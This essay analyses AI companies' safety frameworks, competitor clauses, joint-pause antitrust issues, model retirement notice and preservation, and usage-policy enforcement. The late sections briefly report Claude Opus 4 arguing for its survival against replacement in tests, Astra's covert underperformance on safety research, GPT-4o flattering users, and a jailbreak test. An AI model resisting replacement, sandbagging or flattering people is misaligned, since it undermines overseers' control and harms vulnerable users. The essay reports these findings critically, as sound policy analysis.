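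On this view, Anthropic's change of May 2025 is the most worrying of the three because it reduced what a safeguard had to do just before the company first had to have that safeguard. The technical change may have been small, but it did the most damage to the idea that a company sets the standard first and then builds to meet it. Anthropic's longer evaluation interval applied to future tests, and the company admitted that it had missed the old one. OpenAI left its text alone and tightened its practices.

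A simple rule would preserve most of the flexibility. Companies could tighten a framework immediately, but looser terms would take effect only after, say, 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic's revision of May 14, 2025 would have applied from August 12. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard, delay the release, or publicly declare and explain an exception. If the older standard was mistaken, declaring an exception would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment but little other harm.

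### What a good sunset clause would need

A sunset clause needs a date, someone with the authority to decide, and a default if nobody acts. The White House clause has none of these. The companies could fix this by having a named body review each of the eight commitments separately on a fixed date. The body could end a commitment only by stating in writing which law had replaced it. Otherwise, the commitment would continue until the next review.

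A body other than the company itself should approve revisions that loosen its commitments. Anthropic could give its trust a veto over such revisions, since the trust already approves the choice of external reviewers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which Zvi mentions under its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could approve changes to promises that several companies share if people from outside the three companies held most of the votes.

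The part of a sunset clause that needs the most care is what happens if nobody acts. When a legislature lets a police surveillance power expire, the public returns to a safer position. But a safety commitment protects the public, so if it expired by default, the company could escape it by doing nothing. Automatic expiry is better suited to permissions. For example, a company's approval to keep releasing new models could lapse after six months unless it had published an up-to-date risk assessment. Customers would keep the models they already had, so the penalty for a late report would be mild enough to enforce.

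## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI and Anthropic have tied parts of their safety frameworks to how their competitors behave. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer builds a dangerous system with weaker ones. Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models only if it has a clear lead or if its closest competitors are all careful. No company seems to have publicly invoked such a clause, so the wording of the clauses is the best guide to how they would work.

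### OpenAI's permission to relax its safeguards

OpenAI added its competitor clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of OpenAI's tracked categories, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements in the same area, so a rival's careless biology model would not justify weaker protection against hacking. OpenAI can make the adjustment only if:

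- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI least when the world is already in the most danger, because a second dangerous model adds less to the total risk if one is already widely available. The clause also doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its original safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws the system.

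The 2023 version of the framework had no such clause, so its limits applied whatever other companies did. OpenAI could deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. Fortune (2025) described the deployment limit as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The rule was a little looser than that, because a model with High capability could qualify once safeguards had reduced its risk, and OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough.

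Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards in an ordinary release decision, without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause.

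Two other rules limit how far OpenAI can relax its requirements in response to competitors. It measures High capability in biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model doesn't make OpenAI's model count as less dangerous. Its Frontier Governance Framework also seems to have no competitor clause, so OpenAI would still have to keep the remaining risk at a level it considers acceptable.

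### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build them before it could follow the required safety procedures. The promise had an exception from the start, though people often describe it as unconditional. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

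Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

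Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He correctly notes that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the warning was in a footnote, where most of the public had no reason to look, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

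Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would lead governments to require safeguards from everyone. US policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
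- **Standards that one company may be unable to meet.** The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The last reason is the strongest, since a promise to do something impossible amounts to a promise to stop indefinitely. The first is less convincing, because Anthropic reports that it had dealt with unclear results by applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution, and it could have continued to do so. Anthropic also considered keeping the commitment but defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply. Openly removing the commitment was better than this option, which Anthropic rejected as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

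Williams and Freund observe that before the revision, Anthropic started with demanding standards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with more modest standards and raises them if rivals are careful or if it is well ahead. For example, protection against the theft of model weights by state-backed hackers used to be a future requirement for Anthropic and is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

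### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The commitments that replaced the pause are in Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy:

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
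| Careful competitors | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

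The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A model that made it much easier to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but fell short of this threshold, would not trigger either promise.

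Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and believes its nearest rival is a year behind. It must hold the model back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. In April, with the argument unfinished, it learns that the rival will have a similar model in May. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its first promise lapses. The second applies only if the rival can make a strong safety argument. If the rival can't, neither promise requires Anthropic to wait, although its own model is no safer than in January.

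The main gap in Appendix A is therefore a close race that includes at least one careless company, which Anthropic considers quite likely. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says it wants to prepare for a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't require Anthropic to pause in those cases.

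If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and decides to continue wholly or partly because other developers' models already impose similar risks, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its judgment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

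If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the strongest check on Anthropic's use of competitors as a justification, because neither body has to accept the chief executive's view. But Risk Reports aren't tied to releases, so a model might already be in use when the board and the trust consider the argument. The policy also doesn't define how a major role differs from a minor one.

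### Google, Meta and xAI

Google included a broader condition in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in February 2025. It recommended its protections to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. Google didn't promise to confirm what rivals were doing, announce a change or remain more careful than the least careful company, all of which OpenAI promised two months later.

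Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison with competitors in its definition of the highest risk level. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If a competitor's model already made the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, so Meta didn't need a separate clause about competitors. xAI's 2025 framework doesn't seem to contain comparable wording.

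### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for these conditions rests on a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Imagine two companies that can either wait for better safeguards or go ahead. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
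| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains one point by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

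A conditional promise can change the result. Suppose A commits to wait for as long as it sees B waiting. If B secretly goes ahead, A notices with probability *p* and goes ahead too, which leaves B with 1 point. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. B can therefore expect 4 − 3*p* points, which is less than the 3 it gets by waiting if *p* is above one third. But if going ahead alone is worth 10 points instead of 4, *p* must be above about 78%. Companies therefore need to get better at checking on each other as a lead in AI becomes more valuable.

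Anthropic also makes a stronger claim, which doesn't follow from the table. It argues that a careful company that pauses alone can make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is true only if the company's research and influence reduce risk by more than its models add. For example, if its models add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a lone pause does harm if its research and influence remove three points, but helps if they remove only one. Nobody can measure either effect well, and a company with a valuable model to release has an obvious reason to prefer estimates that show a pause would do harm.

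The record since February suggests that companies can tolerate short delays. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra on its own initiative, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says was independent of any security incident. These pauses show that the claim "no company can slow down alone" is too strong, though they don't show that a company could wait a year for safeguards while its rivals caught up.

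### How one clause can set off another

OpenAI designed its clause to avoid a race to the bottom. Its promise to stay more protective than the careless rival sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on how protective the rival is. If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful developer could indirectly lower everyone's standards. Anthropic fears a similar outcome if one developer pauses alone.

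OpenAI's clause could also affect Anthropic's. Suppose a third company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards in response. Anthropic might then conclude that OpenAI no longer has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic's second promise to delay applies only if every close competitor has such an argument, so it would no longer apply. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have become less cautious while following their own policies.

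Mistakes could start the same process. If each of five companies had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival had become careless, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Companies keep their unreleased models and many of their safeguards secret, so such mistakes are plausible.

The companies also judge for themselves whether their clauses apply. OpenAI names no outside body to confirm its finding about a rival, and Anthropic's first promise ends when Anthropic no longer "believes" it is far ahead. A lead is hard to measure. For example, estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind range from about two months to seven, depending on the test. Anthropic doesn't say which measure it would use or how many months would count as a significant lead.

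A more basic objection is that these promises fail when the public needs them most. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations: when one company is far ahead and can wait without losing much, and when all companies are careful and the danger is smaller. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The best reply is that an unconditional promise would probably fail there too, because the company would amend it. Even if so, amending it would at least force the company to break its word in public.

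### The reaction to Anthropic's revision

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively, mainly because removing the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable but justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

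They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

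Their preference for honesty is sound, but the incentive they identify remains in the new policy. Anthropic can still justify a release partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Board and trust approval makes this harder but does not remove the incentive. Anthropic could also have kept the commitment and let an independent body decide whether the exception applied. Williams and Freund suggest smaller additions, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level.

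The most prominent criticism came nine months later, on November 18, 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published "MisAnthropic", a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. They accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while it retreats from its commitments and moves towards AI that improves itself. One of their main examples is that Anthropic removed the pause commitment. The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

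The signers are right that Anthropic removed the commitment, though it had been weaker than many people thought. Their number and fame add less to the argument than the headlines suggested, because some of them want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust across the field than that an unconditional pause would have worked.

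Anthropic had already given most of its answer in February, when it argued that some safeguards make sense only if other companies adopt them too. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about the company included version 3.0. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly decisions Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, applying strict filters on biology, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that the cost was substantial. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but outsiders can't predict from them when it will do so next, which the old commitment was meant to let them do.

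Williams and Freund proposed a different test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the problem is collective action, they argued, the company should push harder for rules that bind everyone. It has done more of this since they wrote. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic has also tried to weaken bills in California and New York, and Zvi objects that a draft federal bill from the company, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden much state law.

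### Whether any company has invoked a clause

OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, and the company doesn't seem to have made one. It arguably could have invoked the clause, because by autumn 2026 several Chinese developers had released open-weight models that were good at hacking, and anyone can remove the safeguards from such models. OpenAI instead announced stricter safeguards for Astra and rated them sufficient, without citing rivals as a reason to lower its requirements.

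Anthropic doesn't appear to have invoked Appendix A either. The appendix's extra disclosures apply only if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high. Its summer Risk Report rated the risk from misaligned models as low, and Zvi notes that METR questioned the method but agreed with the conclusion. As long as Anthropic considers the risk low, it doesn't need to argue that competitors are just as dangerous.

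Companies also compare themselves with rivals without invoking these clauses. In June Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other available models could find the same software flaws, and Moonshot aimed only to keep its open model below the frontier in hacking. Both comparisons depend on what competitors have released, but neither company had to follow a procedure first. The lack of formal invocations is therefore weak evidence of how much competition affects release decisions.

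### Antitrust limits on an agreed delay

If each company fears waiting alone, they could all agree to wait. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why US competition law makes an agreement to wait risky.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court considered the reasons for a pause, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding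 would endanger the public.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one model's failure on a safety test leads its developer and others to pause similar work:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate; easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
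| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and verification, would also prove that an agreement exists. Published competitor clauses avoid much of this risk because each company sets its own conditions. But a company needs good information about its rivals to apply those conditions, and private exchanges about model release dates could look like coordination. It is safer for companies to publish their safeguards or let an independent evaluator assess them.

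OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin reassuring the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should "justify recklessness". His position is consistent with Felstead's analysis for steps each company takes alone, such as writing a safety case before a training run. It is slightly at odds with OpenAI's own clause, which lets competitors' conduct affect its safeguards.

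On November 30 OpenAI went further and proposed common standards, under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the standards are meant to keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. The proposal also doesn't settle how the standards would be enforced. If companies privately agreed to stop at a threshold, they could face the same antitrust problem as with a joint pause.

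A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove that problem, because firms would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI risks to humanity as a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission is more realistic, since both agencies have opened an inquiry into how competitors may work together. The guidance could specify when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause, though private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

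## Retiring models: notice periods and preserved access

No company seems to have invoked a competitor clause, but companies' promises about retiring models apply several times a year. Some specify a minimum notice period, so outsiders can check whether a company kept its promise by comparing the announcement and retirement dates.

Companies often call retirement "sunsetting". OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retirements for developers, uses "sunset" and "shut down" interchangeably to mean that a model is no longer accessible. Like a sunset clause, a retirement takes effect on a set date unless the company changes its mind, but it ends customers' access to a product instead of ending a rule.

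### The notice that companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI make their firmest promises to developers who reach the models through an API:

| Company | Developers using the API | People using the company's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Not covered by the deprecation policy |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; at least 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | "Plenty of advance notice", with no minimum |

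Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should stay available until at least November 9, 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement schedules.

In about autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice before a model was retired, except for the Claude 1 models, which had a 60-day period because few customers still used them. Sixty days has since become the general minimum. Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in June 2025, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 got only 76 days in August. Every model whose retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 has had between 60 and 62 days, at most two days more than the minimum.

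OpenAI allows itself to retire models on a faster timeline if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. This is sensible, since a company that finds a dangerous fault shouldn't have to keep serving the model for six months. Governments can also force a company to stop serving a model, as when a US order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without notice. But OpenAI's policy doesn't require it to say when it is using the exception. In August 2026 the policy still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that sentence by November.

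Between August and November, OpenAI also added image models to the group that gets three months' notice. It gave its older image models 182 days' notice in June, but gave gpt-image-2 only 92 days in November.

For a customer on a tight budget, a price increase may have much the same effect as a model's retirement. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists an upcoming doubling of Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash alongside the coming shutdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic.

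### From announcement to shutdown

When a company announces that it will retire a model, the model becomes "deprecated". It still works, but it has a shutdown date and usually a named replacement. Anthropic's older policy closed deprecated models to new customers, while its current policy defines them only as models the company no longer recommends. After the shutdown date, requests to the model fail, and software that depends on it breaks until a developer switches to another model. ChatGPT automatically moves existing conversations to a newer model, so users keep their chats but lose the old model's style.

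OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in steps. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027. Their existing models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base models they were built on.

A retired model's replacement may not do the same job. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that GPT-6 Luna, which replaces GPT-4o for developers, costs less per token but reasons before answering by default. That reasoning can raise the bill, slow answers and break older plug-ins. Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, got 184 days' notice but no replacement. For developers using a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", so the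 replacement depends on a customer's level of trusted access.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

Models in a limited preview have weaker protection. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026, the day it released Mythos 5, and almost six months later it still hasn't set a retirement date. Its promise of 60 days' notice covers only "publicly released" models, so the Glasswing partners may have no guaranteed notice.

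### GPT-4o

GPT-4o's retirement caused the most protest of any model's. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from each individual ChatGPT account when that account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) observed that there was "no deprecation period at all". Enterprise and Edu customers could keep the old models for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

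Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI reversed its decision within a week, restoring GPT-4o for all paying users by August 12. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again.

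Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a more specific promise. *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he admitted removing GPT-4o without a transition had been an oversight. In an interview with The Verge, reposted in techyes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*, he said OpenAI would want to warn people "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". In November, OpenAI put a general version in writing in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which says the company will announce sunset periods clearly and "with plenty of advance notice" but doesn't specify how much.

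On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The full sequence of retirements looks like this:

| Where people used GPT-4o | Announced | Shutdown | Days' notice | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | August 7, 2025 | As GPT-5 arrived | 0 | None known |
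| API, chat version | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 | 3 months, under the 2026 policy |
| ChatGPT, individual plans | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 | "Plenty of notice" |
| Custom GPTs on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | January 29, 2026 | April 3, 2026 | 64 | "Plenty of notice" |
| API, first version (May 2024) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| API, later versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 6 months |

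Fifteen days is hardly plenty of notice, and it is much shorter than the notice Turley compared it to. In April 2025 OpenAI had given developers three months' notice before retiring its reasoning model o1-preview and six months' notice for the smaller o1-mini. Business customers who had built Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) kept GPT-4o for seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, who had led the protest. GPT-5, which left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, had a sunset period of 93 days.

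In OpenAI's defense, it had warned people in August 2025 that it would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o. But 0.1% of users is still 100,000 people for every 100 million. The figure probably also understates demand among those who could choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

The notice for the later API versions is a clearer failure, because OpenAI had promised six months' notice. Six months from October 14 would be April 14, 2027, so the shutdown comes 90 days too early. Digital Matters points out that OpenAI gave no reason. The safety exception might allow the early shutdown, but OpenAI hasn't said it is relying on that exception. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

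ChatGPT users still can't predict how much warning they will get before a model is retired. On the same day in May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a 30-day sunset period for GPT-4.5 and a 90-day one for o3. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on October 14, apparently with no earlier entry in the notes, according to Releasebot's copy of them, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. On November 23, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-5.6 Sol, which will have spent 167 days in ChatGPT, less than the notice period OpenAI promises developers. Members of Daybreak Blue will keep access to Sol.

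### Safety reasons for and against retirement

OpenAI didn't present GPT-4o's retirement as a safety measure, but others did. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* recounts the argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. Quartz (2026) reports that some users called the model a best friend and that it often validated their choices.

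That argument has some force, since a model that flatters people can harm someone who is unwell. But users' attachment to a model doesn't by itself prove that the model harms them. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes users who described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid and as vital support for people with disabilities and chronic illness.

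OpenAI could also protect vulnerable users without removing the older model. In October 2025 it trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, and began sending it sensitive parts of conversations when users had chosen a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Users of an older model can therefore get a newer one's safeguards, at least when the system detects that part of a conversation is sensitive.

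If people depend on a model, removing it abruptly may hurt the same people the retirement is supposed to protect. It would be better to close the model to new users first and give existing users several months to adjust. OpenAI is doing roughly this with its fine-tuning customers.

Retiring a capable model can make hacking harder if the model is easier to jailbreak than its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer requests than Astra in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, although the test's design favoured the newer model. Removing Sol from ChatGPT gives attackers fewer ways to reach it, but the benefit is limited because OpenAI hasn't announced a date for shutting it down in the API.

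Researchers also can't repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. Landolt and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.1 to play the five experts whose estimates underlie *The Oracle's Gambit*. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.1 from the API on April 1, 2027, after which outsiders will generally be unable to question the same panel. In October 2026, someone on the developer forum was looking for archived answers from a version of GPT-3.5.

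Safety researchers particularly need old models. For example, comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI tell that Astra's covert underperformance on safety research was new. OpenAI can keep its old models for such comparisons, but independent researchers depend on whatever access it offers.

### Anthropic's preservation commitments

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models Anthropic puts to significant internal use after that date. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls this "a small and low-cost first step". Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back later, but doesn't give anyone access in the meantime.

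Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it. Staff ask about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. The company keeps the transcripts with its own analysis of the model's deployment. It didn't promise to publish them or to act on the model's answers.

Two of Anthropic's four reasons are the drawbacks for users and for research. A third, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no other option, it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors".

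Anthropic reasons that a model will have less reason to resist retirement if retirement is less final and the model has some way to state its wishes. This is plausible, but the company cites no test showing that preserving weights or interviewing models changes how they behave. A model would also have to know about these commitments and believe them. Anthropic also trains its models to respond to retirement more calmly, so if resistance declined, it would be hard to tell which measure had worked.

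Anthropic first tried the interviews on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were broadly neutral about its retirement. They included requests to standardise the process and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic standardised the process and provided the support through a help page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, which advises users to keep in mind that most Anthropic models are deprecated about a year after release.

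Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, and Anthropic did more than it had promised. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying users of the Claude app and to developers who request it. Its interview responses included a request for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

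Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. The newsletter illustrates the difficulty, because Opus 3 expressed a general wish to share its ideas and it was Anthropic that suggested the blog. Continued access is more useful in practice because people who relied on Opus 3 can keep using it and researchers can still study it.

Anthropic said it wasn't committing to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It has since retired seven more, from Claude Haiku 3.5 in February to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and doesn't appear to have announced similar access for any of them. It still hopes to make its past models public again but has set no date.

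Publishing a model's weights would preserve access more reliably. OpenAI can't retire its gpt-oss models, for example, because anyone can run the weights it released in August 2025. In a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI was asked to publish Sora 2's weights before that model's shutdown. That would have kept Sora 2 available, but OpenAI would have lost control over it. Access on request, as with Opus 3, lets a company keep that control while giving researchers most of what they need.

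## Usage policies: what they forbid and how they have been changed and enforced

Staged release determines who can use a company's hosted model. Everyone given access, from preview partners to free users, must accept a usage policy that sets out what they may do with it. These limits have little effect unless the company can detect violations and keep banned customers from returning under another name.

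Enforcement gets harder as access widens. A company can call 50 preview partners, but with hundreds of millions of users it needs software to pick out the few conversations a person should review.

### From a rule to a ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its products, including people using another company's app built on Claude. If Anthropic's Safeguards Team suspects a violation, it may warn the user or limit, suspend, or end their access. The warning seems to have been added in the version that took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the text.

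Anthropic says that triggering one of its real-time filters doesn't by itself mean that someone has broken the usage policy. This is sensible because the filters also stop harmless requests, so treating every block as a violation would punish many innocent people.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake. Anthropic also has an appeal form for banned accounts, but the part of its policy that lists penalties doesn't mention it. Neither policy sets a deadline for deciding an appeal or gives anyone outside the company a say in the decision. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can switch to another one, but a firm whose product runs on the API could lose its customers while it waits for a decision.

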